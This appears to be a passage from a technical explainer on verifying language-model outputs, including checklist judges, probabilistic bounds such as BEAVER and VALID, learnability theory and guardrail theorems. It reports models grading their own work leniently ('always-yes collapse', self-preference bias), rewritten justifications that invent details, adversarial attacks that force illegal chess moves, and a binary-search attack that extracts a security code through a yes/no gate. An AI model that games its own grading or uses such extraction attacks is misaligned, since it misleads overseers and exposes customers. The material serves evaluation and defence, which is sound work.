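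Zhou and Tan (2026) report clearer gains with *AutoChecklist*, a software library that combines ten published methods. They used 100 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, each with a known preferred answer. GPT-5 mini wrote a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-5 scored both answers against it.

| How the model wrote the list | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
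|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the prompt | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0.92 |
| By contrasting better and worse answers | 70 | 14 | 16 | 0.79 |

Cohen's d is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and researchers usually call values around 0.8 large. The lists did worse on a new task, scoring 100 authors' replies to peer reviews, where their scores correlated with the reviewers' ratings at 0.27 at best. A gate also has to decide correctly about each answer, which is harder than ranking answers well on average. Even in the better row, the list did not score the preferred answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. Zhou and Tan warn against replacing human judgement with checklist scores in high-stakes settings without careful validation.

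Checklists can also be badly written. Dash and colleagues name four faults: items that combine several requirements, items that split one requirement too finely, items that the instruction doesn't call for, and missing requirements. Their example is an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". An item that covers both mentioning Paris and using three bullet points combines two requirements, so a judge may tick it when only one is met. "Is the response engaging?" adds a requirement that could make a valid response fail. If the list left out the ban on "travel", satisfying every item would no longer imply that the response follows the instruction.

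The experiments in *Soft-SVeRL* indicate how much such faults matter. *Soft-SVeRL* trained a model with reinforcement learning, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the share of ticked items as the reward. The trained model scored 75.1% on IFEval when an earlier version of itself had written the lists, 82.4% when the stronger model DeepSeek R1 had written them, and 85.9% when each list consisted of the true requirements. Also replacing the judge with exact code raised the score to 87.2%, a further gain of 1.3 points, compared with the 3.5 points gained by replacing DeepSeek R1's lists with the true requirements.

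### Ten items at 97% accuracy

Suppose a checklist has ten items and a judge gets each one right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%. To raise that chance to 97%, the judge would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each item.

The gate wrongly blocks 26% of outputs that satisfy all ten items. It releases an output that fails one item only when the judge wrongly ticks that item and correctly ticks the other nine, which happens 2.3% of the time. A long list of fairly accurate checks therefore errs mostly by blocking good outputs.

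When one model reads the same text ten times, its judgments are unlikely to be independent, as with votes among checkers. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the judge wrongly ticks all the unsatisfied items or none of them, and wrongly rejects all the satisfied items or none of them.

| Unsatisfied items in the output | Released if errors are independent | Released if errors come together |
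|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 97% |
| One | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Three | 0.002% | 2.9% |

Correlated errors make the gate block fewer good outputs, but they remove the extra protection against outputs with several faults. A team that assumed the errors were independent would expect almost never to release a record with three faults, but the true rate could be over a thousand times higher.

Putting several checklist items into one request can increase errors. Peng and colleagues tried this to save computation. When a request contained four or five items about a coding record, every model they tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. On the research reports, which were shorter, the changes in accuracy were small and mixed.

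Asking the same model again helps only with errors that vary from run to run. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items across eight runs, which measures repeatability, not accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from repeated votes came from the first three to five. Asking different models helps more, since the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records.

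### When a model ticks its own list

A judge's average accuracy is weak evidence of how it treats its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned 5,685 software tests into checklist items. They had a judge read a program and predict whether it would pass each test, then compared the predictions with the real results.

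GPT-5 was right on 97% of the items, the same accuracy as in the ten-item example. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly tick the item for its own program as for one written by a model from another family. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some models showed no such bias.

A strong model's rare failures might be harder to spot, so the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty groups where it had failures to judge. On IFEval, its ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error wide enough to include no bias. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias there without eliminating it.

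Training can make self-assessment much worse. Dash and colleagues rewarded a model for ticking checklist items on its own answers. Such a model can increase its reward by writing better answers or by grading them more leniently, and ordinary training does not distinguish between the two. Over 400 training steps, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, a failure the researchers call "always-yes collapse". They later reached 77.0% by adding correctly labelled examples, penalising ticks on failed answers and taking several votes per item. A shop that retrained its assistant to complete more checklists would create the same incentive.

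A judge may also check an explanation of the output instead of the output itself. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant that compared NeurIPS authors' checklist answers with their papers. The researchers then had another model rewrite the authors' justifications in three rounds, using the assistant's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, but some of the rewritten justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a placeholder web address for the code. The judge of a refund record should therefore receive the record and the shop's logs, but not the assistant's account of why the record is correct.

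### What checklists add to formal conditions

The main argument for checklists is that they can cover requirements nobody has managed to formalise. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 refund messages mislead customers, but every record fits the schema. An exact check of FORM stops none of those messages. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of message stops 27 of them but also blocks 97 good ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile if an employee reviews the blocked messages.

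Checklists also prompt people to look for what is missing. A reader who checks a message for errors may not notice that it never mentions the right to a cash refund, but a checklist can include an item for it. In the NeurIPS experiment, authors submitted 234 checklists to the assistant and returned 78 surveys. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make, such as adding details about experiments. The participants were volunteers. Of the 52 who commented on problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

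A third benefit is that a completed list with times, names and reasons helps the shop trace a fault. If a customer complains about a misleading message, the shop can check whether the list had no item for the fault, the checker ticked the item wrongly, or the tick belonged to an earlier draft. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a record showing only that the message "passed" would not distinguish them.

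### Procedure and outcome in surgery

Surgery provides well-known evidence on whether completing a procedure improves results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a study of a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams paused to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals introduced the list to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied afterwards, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

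The researchers also tracked six safety steps. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the change and 57% after it. Outcomes improved even though teams still missed at least one step for many patients. But the study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from other changes at the hospitals or from the teams knowing that researchers were watching.

Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found a much smaller effect. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, but in an accompanying editorial the surgeon Lucian Leape argued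 that many teams had probably not really used it.

The Ontario result shows that a high completion rate need not bring a clear improvement in outcomes, although the list may have helped, since the data were also compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death. A shop that introduces a refund checklist should therefore count wrong refunds and misled customers as well as completed lists.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

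The European Union's AI Act relies on a provider's own assessment for many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, does the following:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.
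3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. No outside body has to take part. The rules are stricter for some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

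Internal control does not meet the four requirements for verifying an output, and the Act does not present it as meeting them. Requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy leave room for judgement, and the provider assesses its own work. The assessment also covers the system and its documentation, so it cannot establish that a particular credit decision is valid.

The procedure produces documentation and a signed declaration. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and authorities can inspect it and impose penalties for breaches. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it must assess the system again so that the declaration still describes the system in use.

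## Bounding how often a model produces invalid outputs

A provider that assesses a whole system, as the EU AI Act requires, needs evidence about outputs the model has not written yet, such as a bound on how often the model produces invalid ones. This bound is useful even with a gate, because the share of invalid messages that get past an imperfect checker depends on how many invalid drafts the checker receives. The bound matters more when there is no gate, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without the developer's gate.

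Testers have to sample a model's possible outputs for a prompt or search a small part of them, because a list of every output would be far too long to build, even for messages of 100 tokens. With a full list, they could check each output and add up the probabilities of the invalid ones.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the shop generates n independent replies to one request, checks them all and finds no invalid ones. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

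p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A thousand valid replies with no invalid ones give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. If one of the n replies is invalid, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The 95% confidence level means that a tester who repeats the procedure many times will get a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

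This bound covers one prompt. To cover a distribution of prompts, the shop can draw 3,000 past requests at random and generate one reply to each. If all 3,000 replies are valid, the average failure rate over such requests is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

Even when the average failure rate is low, one type of request can fail every time. Suppose one customer in 2,000 asks to split a refund between two gift cards, and the assistant always gets this wrong. A sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of containing no such request. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, since the average failure rate is 0.05%. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their requests instead of drawing them at random from past ones.

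A large advantage of sampling is that the checker can be slow. Employees can't read every message before the shop sends it, but they could read 3,000 of them once and judge by hand whether each satisfies TRUTH. Their mistakes weaken the bound. If they notice only 90% of misleading messages and find none in the sample of 3,000, the bound is about 0.11% instead of 0.1%.

### Searching the tree of possible outputs

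A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can get bounds that don't depend on chance. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability P that the reply to a given prompt is valid. Both bounds are sound, meaning that P always lies between them.

BEAVER stores the beginnings of replies in a tree, which the researchers call a token trie. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of a beginning is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier. Each one is a valid complete reply, an invalid complete reply, or unresolved. The bounds are

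lower bound = total probability of the valid replies found,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the invalid replies found.

The gap between them is the total probability of everything unresolved. BEAVER repeats two steps:

1. Select the unresolved item with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete reply, run the checker on it. If it is only a beginning, run the model once and add every possible next token to the tree.

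Suppose a customer asks where a refund is, the assistant answers in at most two words, and the shop's WORDING list bans "today". The model's first word is "Sent" with probability 0.7, "Arriving" with probability 0.2 and "Delayed" with probability 0.1. After "Sent", it stops with probability 0.9 and adds "today" with probability 0.1. After "Arriving", it adds "today" with probability 0.6 and "soon" with probability 0.4. After "Delayed", it stops with probability 0.95 and adds "today" with probability 0.05.

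| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt: "Sent" 0.7, "Arriving" 0.2, "Delayed" 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it after "Sent": complete reply "Sent" 0.63, "Sent today" 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| Check "Sent": valid | 0.63 | 1 |
| Run it after "Arriving": "Arriving today" 0.12, "Arriving soon" 0.08 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Check "Arriving today": invalid | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Run it after "Delayed": complete reply "Delayed" 0.095, "Delayed today" 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
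| Check "Delayed": valid | 0.725 | 0.88 |
| Check "Arriving soon": valid | 0.805 | 0.88 |
| Check "Sent today": invalid | 0.805 | 0.81 |

Only "Delayed today" is still unresolved, so the gap between the bounds is 0.005. The shop could have stopped at any row and still had correct bounds. If it only wanted to know whether at least 90% of replies are valid, it could have stopped after the fifth row, where the upper bound falls to 0.88.

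The tester chooses a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved beginning of an output has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that builds the tree this way can reach ε with fewer runs of the model. A beginning is always at least as probable as anything that continues it, so any such program must expand every beginning with probability above ε. BEAVER expands only those.

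A reply has only one beginning of any given length, so fewer than 1/ε beginnings of that length can have a probability above ε. BEAVER therefore needs at most about 1/ε runs per token of maximum reply length, which is about 32,000 runs for ε = 0.001 and replies of up to 32 tokens.

BEAVER's bounds could stay far apart for long replies, because each one is so improbable. If the model gives every token of a 100-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003, and BEAVER would never reach the end of it at a tolerance of 0.001. A shop could still use BEAVER on the order number and the amount, which come first in the refund record and take only a few tokens.

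### What BEAVER found in five models

In the 2026 version of their study, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three conditions:

- Privacy: the reply contains no email address from a leaked set of 3,294, taken from the emails of the company Enron.
- Secure code: a completion of a C or C++ program matches none of a detector's rules for insecure code.
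- Toxicity: a classifier scores the reply below 0.5 for toxicity.

The researchers tested each condition on 300 prompts, which paired ordinary test requests with system prompts written to provoke violations. Replies were limited to 16 tokens for the privacy condition and 32 for the other two. The researchers called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of replies violate the condition, and safe if it proved that at most 10% do.

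| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A model's results on one condition did not reliably predict its results on the other. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but about as many as Gemma for insecure code. BEAVER left 46% of the code prompts undecided after reaching its limit of 2,500 model runs per prompt. It took about two minutes per prompt, and running 32 prompts at once let it finish 300 in under 25 minutes.

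The comparison program draws complete replies at random and adds up the probability of each distinct reply. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated reply adds nothing to the total, and in the refund example 63% of its draws would be "Sent". Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for insecure code, with fewer model runs than the sampling program. On the short privacy replies, the two programs classified prompts similarly, but the sampling program needed 13 times as many runs.

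A tester who accepts 95% confidence can use the simpler method of sampling replies and counting failures. If 29 sampled replies are all valid, the tester can conclude at that confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. At 32 tokens each, the replies take 928 runs of the model, one per token. This method would probably have classified many of the prompts that the comparison program left undecided. BEAVER's advantages are that its bounds are certain and that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same ones.

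"Safe" is also a loose standard here, since a safe prompt may still produce a violation in one reply out of ten. To prove a failure rate below 0.1%, BEAVER would have to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability, which is unrealistic for free-form text.

These verdicts are about single prompts. To cover a distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 prompts as a random sample from all pairings of their requests with their hostile system prompts. For privacy, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the pairings are risky for every model. For toxicity, the figure was at least 83% for three of the models, but only 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The statistical uncertainty comes only from generalizing from the 300 prompts to the whole distribution, since the verdict on each prompt is certain.

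The researchers also applied BEAVER to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled pieces of reasoning and bounded the probability of a bad answer after each one. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, and a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

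BEAVER's guarantees depend on the checker, the length limit and the sampling temperature, which was 1 in every test. BEAVER needs the probability of every token it explores, so developers can run it on their own models, but companies that use a model through a provider's API usually can't.

### Proving that rare failures exist

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the remaining failures may be so rare that a sample contains none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also explores a tree of possible reply beginnings, but searches directly for harmful replies instead of probable ones.

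The method assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, just as a violated safety property stays violated. It can therefore stop extending a reply as soon as it becomes harmful, and count the probability of all replies that begin that way. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, since any harmful replies the method missed could only add to it.

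The researchers guide the search using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. They average the activations for 64 harmful replies and for 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents harm. The search prioritizes beginnings that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less and the bound is weaker but still correct.

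In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 produced no harmful reply in 1,000 tokens, which put the probability of one below about 5%. With the same number of tokens, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, the proven minimum was only about 4 × 10^−19, so a bound for one temperature can be useless for another.

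In another test, the search found an odd token, "IAA", that the model rarely wrote but that led to harmful replies when it appeared. The developer could use such examples in further training.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their own faster version of the method proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did with the same budget. Here, the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5%, a range of about five orders of magnitude.

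Other researchers try to estimate the probability within such a range. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, each conditional on the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. Unlike a bound, an estimate can be too high or too low, so these methods need careful testing on cases where the probability is known.

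### A bound that holds for every prompt

None of these methods covers new prompts that an attacker might invent. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) describes a method, VALID, whose bound holds for every possible prompt. VALID is meant to keep a specialised chatbot on its topic, for example to stop a health chatbot from giving advice on tax fraud.

VALID uses two models. The main model L reads the user's prompt x and writes a reply y. The guide model G is a small model that its developers train only on texts about the permitted topic. G never sees the prompt, so an attacker has no way to influence it. For each request, the software does the following:

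1. Draw a reply y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute L(y|x), the probability that the main model gives this reply, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text.
3. If L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), release the reply. The operator sets the number k.
4. Otherwise, discard the reply and try again. After T failed attempts, decline to answer.

The bound follows in two steps. On a single attempt, the probability that VALID draws and releases a particular reply y is L(y|x) if y passes the test, and zero if it doesn't. Replies that pass satisfy L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y) in both cases. With T attempts, it is at most T times as large:

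probability that the system writes y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for all prompts.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with artificial numbers. Suppose the main model gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. With k = 2, the main model's probability may be up to four times the guide's for each token. The on-topic reply passes with a ratio of 2, and the off-topic reply fails with a ratio of 10. If the off-topic reply has ten tokens, G(y) is 10^−20, and the probability that the system writes that reply in a single attempt is at most 2^20 × 10^−20, or about 10^−14, for any prompt.

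The weakness is that the bound applies to each reply separately. An attacker who wants help with tax fraud doesn't care about the exact words, and there may be more than 10^14 ways to phrase the advice. To bound the probability of getting any off-topic reply at all, the shop would have to add up the bounds for every such reply. In the example, the total for ten-token replies is below 1 only if the guide gives all off-topic replies of that length a combined probability of less than about one in a million. This requirement gets exponentially stricter as replies get longer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the total.

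"Off topic" also can't be defined exactly. The framework's forbidden set F contains unwanted replies outside the permitted topic, and may leave out harmless nonsense. In the experiments, a collection of sample texts stands in for F. For a medical chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, the guide model had 184 million parameters and was trained on questions and answers about medical research. The forbidden samples were questions and answers on subjects such as geography. The certificate for the whole topic is the largest bound among the samples, so it doesn't cover off-topic texts that nobody collected.

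The researchers suggest a bound of about 10^−9 for an operator who receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. Ten requests per second make about 315 million a year, so this bound is low enough for a single forbidden text. For a collection of 1,000 texts, a bound of 10^−9 on each would still allow up to 315 forbidden replies a year.

VALID would help little with the refund assistant's TRUTH condition. "We have refunded $40 to your card" is on topic whether or not the shop has sent the money, and the guide has no access to the payment log.

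The methods cover different inputs and establish different things.

| Method | Inputs covered | What it establishes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample of replies to one prompt | One prompt | Failure rate is below a limit | 95% confidence |
| Clean sample of replies to random prompts | A distribution of prompts | Average failure rate is below a limit | 95% confidence |
| BEAVER | One prompt | Failure rate lies between two limits | Certain |
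| BEAVER on random prompts | A distribution of prompts | Share of risky prompts is above a limit | 95% confidence |
| Search for rare harms | One prompt | Failure rate is above a limit | Certain |
| VALID | All prompts | Probability of each particular reply is below a limit | Certain |

The bounds are certain only for the model, sampling settings and checker that the tester used, so a provider that updates its model has to compute them again.

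### Whether a model can learn to be always valid

If training could produce a model that writes only valid outputs, we would not need to measure how often it fails. Computer scientists have studied whether this is possible in an idealised setting since the 1960s. In this setting, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all valid refund records. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. The learner sees only these valid examples and may use unlimited computation.

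In 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that for some lists of languages, a learner cannot always work out which one the adversary picked. An example with numbers instead of text shows why. Let L_n contain all the even numbers and the odd numbers up to n, and let L_∞ contain all the whole numbers. The adversary starts as if the answer were L_1, revealing 1 and then even numbers until the learner guesses L_1. It then reveals 3 and more even numbers until the learner guesses L_3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer is L_∞, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on it. If the learner instead never guesses some L_n, it fails when that language is the answer.

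In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied an easier task, in which the learner has to produce new strings that belong to the language but doesn't have to identify the language. They proved that for every list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long one, a learner can produce only valid strings after some finite number of mistakes. In the example, it can produce even numbers that the adversary hasn't revealed, since these belong to every language on the list.

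That strategy avoids invalid outputs but can also exclude valid ones. If the answer is L_∞, the learner never produces an odd number, although every odd number would be valid. In the terms used for gates, the learner is sound but not permissive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has the same tendency, because it moves to ever smaller sets that are more certain to contain only valid outputs.

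Later work measured how much of the language a learner can cover while making only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, recall their earlier result that a learner can always cover at least half. They list the strings in a fixed order and measure coverage as the share of the first n strings that the learner produces, as n grows. No learner can guarantee more in general, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the learner produces them.

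An assistant that covers half of all valid messages might still never write one about store credit. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also require coverage within every large enough region of the language. Under this stricter measure, the best guarantee can be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the list of languages. If the strings lie along a line, one learner can achieve the best guarantee for every language on the list at once. In two or more dimensions, as when a model represents texts by several numbers, doing as well as possible for one language can mean doing worse for another, so the designer has to choose which languages to favour.

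Tolerating rare mistakes can improve coverage. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets the learner keep making mistakes forever, provided that their share of its output shrinks to zero. This helps when the adversary never reveals a large part of the language, because the learner can try strings it isn't sure about. When the adversary reveals almost nothing, coverage can approach 100%, whereas the guarantee for a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes approaches zero.

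These theorems don't certify any real model. They set no limit on how many mistakes the learner makes before it stops making them, and the learner may never detect that it has stopped. They also describe what some learner could achieve with unlimited computation, which may be far from what ordinary training produces.

### Forcing a chess model into illegal moves

Chess is a good test of what ordinary training produces, because its rules are exact and a program can check every move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models, each with 86 million parameters, on records of chess games. The records came from six collections, three of real or high-quality games and three of random legal moves. With the standard training method, a model learned only from the moves in the records. Three other methods also taught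 it which moves were legal at each point, where the pieces stood, or both.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model at the top of that range would make an illegal move in about 1.5% of games in which it made 75 moves.

The researchers then had a program play White against each model. On each turn, the program chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. They ran 1,000 such games against each model, starting from different openings in its training data.

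None of the 24 models was sound. For most of them, at least one attack forced an illegal move in nearly every game. A model trained on ten million random games, for example, made an illegal move in 97% of games against the strongest attack and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

The most robust models had learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. With standard training, such a model made an illegal move in about 38% of games against the strongest attack. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it did well because it steered games towards familiar positions. When they tested this by starting each game with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side, the figure rose to 86%.

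A clean record on typical games was therefore weak evidence about games that an opponent had chosen.

The researchers also trained a simple decoder to read the position of the pieces from a model's activations. In one of the attacks on the Lichess model, the decoded board showed that the move was illegal in about 81% of the cases where the model made an illegal move. The activations contained this information, but the model apparently didn't use it to choose its move. A tester who found a correct board in the activations could therefore wrongly conclude that the model would follow the rules.

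All 24 models had the same small architecture, so the failure rates may not carry over to today's large models. The attack itself works for any condition that a program can check and on any model whose probabilities the tester can read. The operator can also enforce such a condition without further training. A mask that removes illegal moves, or a gate that rejects them, would have stopped every illegal move in the study.

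## Whether a list of conditions can be complete

The rules of chess are a complete list of conditions for a legal move, because "legal" means only that a move obeys them. The refund conditions can be incomplete, because they stand in for what the shop cares about, which is that it owes the money and that the message does not mislead.

People who call such a list complete may mean any of three things:

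- Every condition has a checker that works.
- Any output that meets all the conditions is acceptable for the stated purpose.
- No adversary can obtain an unacceptable output that passes the gate.

A list can have one of these properties without the others. The refund list includes TRUTH, which has no exact checker. If the shop deletes TRUTH, the four remaining conditions all have exact checkers, but a record with a misleading message can meet every condition.

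If the checkers are always right and the conditions do imply acceptability, no adversary can get an unacceptable output past the gate, but an adversary may still combine acceptable ones. Suppose the assistant can see a customer's four-digit security code, and the gate releases only the replies "yes" and "no". Neither reply breaks a rule about what a message may contain, but an attacker who asks "Is the code 5000 or higher?" and keeps halving the range will have the code after at most 14 questions.

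### Closing one gap and opening another

A new condition can only shrink the set of outputs that pass. It may remove good outputs along with the bad ones, as these additions to the refund list would.

| Added condition | Gap it closes | Good record it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The order has no earlier refund | A second $40 for the same kettle | The second of two mugs from one order, returned a week after the first |
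| The money goes to the original payment method | A gift-card purchase refunded to a credit card | A gift-card refund for a customer whose credit card has closed |
| A message that offers store credit mentions the right to a cash refund | An offer that hides this right | A $5 goodwill credit for a customer who has no such right |

Better wording sometimes avoids the problem. The shop could replace the first condition with a limit on the total refunded for the order, which stops the second $40 and allows the second mug. The shop would also have to lock the order while it checks and pays. Otherwise a customer could send two requests at once, and both checks would read the log before either payment appeared in it.

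Conditions that are each sensible can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the shop requires that the refund go to the original card, that the card be open, and that the amount equal the price of the returned item. For a customer who has closed the card, no record meets all three. "Every record that passes is acceptable" is then true only because no record passes. If the conditions are formal, a solver can detect such a conflict. The shop can run the list against last year's requests to count the customers who would have had no valid record.

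Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more useful target than an exact list. The paper is about a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this target exactly when some decidable A lies between O and P. Such an A can exist even if P is undecidable. For example, if O contains only two-line programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them by their form and reject everything else. Similarly, the shop could define O as full refunds to open cards and send all other cases to staff.

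### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Vassilev starts with a policy and defines Γ as the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. The paper mostly discusses prompts, but Vassilev means the argument to cover systems that check outputs too. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. According to the main theorem, every checker has a true statement T, related to the prompts in Γ, such that

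C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof has three steps:

1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt. An attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of that prompt, followed by "Ignore this", and get a longer prompt that works just as well.
2. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for all but finitely many prompts in Γ.
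3. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x. If the checker ever accepted one, this program would output x. But for large n the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts T. So the checker never accepts a proof of T for any x.

The program in the last step is short because n appears in it only once, as a number. If the rest of the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, writing n adds about 20 bits, so the whole program is far shorter than a million bits.

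Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The statements that the checker cannot prove are about the length of the programs that output x, and a gate can block x without any information about that length. By definition, the policy blocks every prompt in Γ, and the proof assumes a program that can list them. A second theorem, for models with a limited context window, uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

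### Gates that no prompt can defeat

Some finite gates are clearly robust. An exact gate for WORDING never releases a banned phrase, whatever the customer types. A gate that releases only 50 approved replies never releases bomb-making instructions, even if the model behind it writes them.

Vassilev limits the result to systems with undesirable information that prompts must not be able to extract. This assumption can be read as excluding the gate with 50 replies. No prompt can extract the instructions through that gate, so the policy need not block any prompts and Γ can be empty. The proof that Γ is infinite requires at least one blocked prompt. If the assumption instead covers every model that has learned something undesirable, the gate with 50 replies is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion.

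The conclusion also depends on what a gate does when it cannot prove anything. A gate that releases whatever it cannot prove unacceptable may release something harmful. A gate that blocks whatever it cannot prove acceptable makes the opposite mistake, and here a theorem like Gödel's does apply. Pérez-Acle considers a rulebook that certifies programs as safe, where "safe" means that they never perform one forbidden action. For any such rulebook, we can write a program that does the following:

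1. Search for a certificate in the rulebook that this very program is safe.
2. If the search finds one, perform the forbidden action.

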